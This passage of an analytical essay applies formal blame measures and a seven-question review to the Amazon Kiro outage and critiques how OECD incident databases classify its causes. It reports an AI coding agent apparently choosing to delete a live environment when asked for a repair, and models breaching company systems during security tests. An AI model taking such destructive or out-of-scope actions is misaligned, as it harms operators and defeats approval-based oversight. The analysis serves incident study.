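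All such scores depend on which factors the investigator includes. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that there may be no single right model of an event. A model of someone's lung cancer that has no variable for smoking can't identify smoking as a cause. Amazon's argument that the same issue could occur with any developer tool similarly leaves out the agent's choice. When the model includes that choice, the choice scores as high as the role.

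The formula also treats people and machines alike, but ordinary observers don't. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a human to be more of a cause than an AI that performed the same action. But when a human set only the goal and the AI chose the means, participants attributed more causal responsibility to the AI. If the engineer asked Kiro for a repair and Kiro decided to delete the environment, these participants might have disagreed with the words "not AI".

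### What could the person have foreseen?

A person can be a necessary cause of harm without having had any reason to expect it. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the person's expected degree of responsibility given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as the others to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

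Suppose that the retailer's engineer saw a 2% chance that a command would delete the live database, and that the deletion could not have happened without her approval. Her degree of blame is then 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02.

An engineer who never considered the danger would score 0, which seems too generous if she was careless. An investigator can instead base the score on what she should have believed. If a careful engineer looking at the same screen would have estimated a 30% chance of deletion, the score is 0.3. Chockler and Halpern also discuss using what a person believes after the event. Once the database has gone, the deletion looks almost certain and the score approaches 1, so a reviewer with hindsight bias may in effect be basing the score on the wrong beliefs.

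The score of 0.02 is for a single approval. If each of the sixty commands carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of at least one deletion that afternoon was 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. The manager's decision to require only one approval per command applied to all sixty. If he knew the risk, and a second approver would have caught the deletion, his degree of blame is about 0.70. The engineer's would be just as high if she had decided at the start to approve everything.

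Investigators will rarely have numbers like these, and the definition leaves out intentions and alternative actions, both of which matter for moral blame. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) partly accounts for alternative actions. It compares the risk of a bad outcome under the chosen action with the risk under an alternative, and reduces the blame if the chosen action was more efficient. In an incident review, either measure is useful mainly because it requires reviewers to state what they think each person knew and could have done.

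### Testing Amazon's statement

Seven questions combine these methods and cover authority, information, time and ability, the four parts of effective control. The table applies the questions to the Kiro incident, using Amazon's statements and the Financial Times account.

| Question | What the public accounts say | What they leave unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Who did what? | An engineer with a misconfigured role let Kiro make changes | Who set up the role, and whether anyone approved the deletion |
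| Which existing standard did the person fail to meet? | The permissions were "broader than expected" | Whether the engineer broke a rule, and whether they knew it |
| Would a comparable colleague have done the same? | AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions | How other engineers used Kiro |
| Did the person have effective control? | Kiro asks for authorisation by default | Whether it asked this time, what it showed and how long the engineer had |
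| What else did the outcome depend on? | The missing second approval and the agent's choice | Why Kiro chose to delete the environment |
| What could each person have foreseen? | A senior AWS employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable" | What the engineer and the managers knew beforehand |
| Does the repair match the stated cause? | Amazon introduced peer review and staff training, among other safeguards | Whether it corrected other broad roles or changed Kiro |

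The answers support the claim that misconfigured access was one cause of the outage. They don't show that the engineer was at fault, because Amazon hasn't said what rule the engineer broke or what Kiro displayed. They also don't support the claim that the cause was "not AI", because Amazon hasn't explained the agent's decision. The internal report might settle all these points.

The repairs only partly match the stated cause. Training is a natural response to user error, but peer review also supplies the second approval that was missing in December, and Amazon's statement doesn't mention that missing approval as a cause. This suggests that whoever chose the repairs had more causes in mind than the statement gives.

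### How incident databases record the cause

Researchers who want to know how often human error causes AI failures may turn to incident databases, which have to fit disputed cases like this one into fixed categories. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* is an entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Its text is marked as AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to report it as the organisation's official view.

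The entry notes that Amazon blamed user error but says the tool's autonomous actions were "central to the events". It classifies the case as an AI incident because a "malfunction" of the AI system directly caused harm. "Malfunction" is a strong word for a decision that nobody outside Amazon can examine. The entry also says at least two outages followed unauthorised changes by Kiro. The Decoder reported that the second involved a different tool, Amazon Q Developer, and that Amazon said the outage didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service.

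The entry has fields for the industry, the type of harm, the people affected and the AI system's task, but none for a human or organisational cause. The same is true of the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests*. Its summary says a misconfiguration let the models reach outside systems, but the explanation of its category says the AI system's "use directly led to this harm".

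A count of causes based on these categories would attribute both incidents to AI and neither to human error. This is the opposite of the bias towards blaming drivers in NHTSA's crash survey. In both cases, the form largely determines the result. A database of AI incidents includes a case only if AI was involved, so it can't show what share of failures AI causes.

A more useful entry would list several causes at different levels, as HFACS does, along with who asserted and who disputes each one. Coders could then record the misconfigured role, the missing approval and the agent's choice in the Amazon entry without choosing between them. They would still depend on what companies publish, much as the pilots in the aviation study depended on the NTSB.

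Even perfect entries in a database of AI incidents wouldn't show whether AI agents make such failures more likely. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To check that, a researcher would need the failure rates for changes made with and without AI, ideally on tasks of similar difficulty. A database of AI incidents can't provide either rate, because it leaves out failures that didn't involve AI and the total number of changes. Amazon could probably calculate both rates from its own records.
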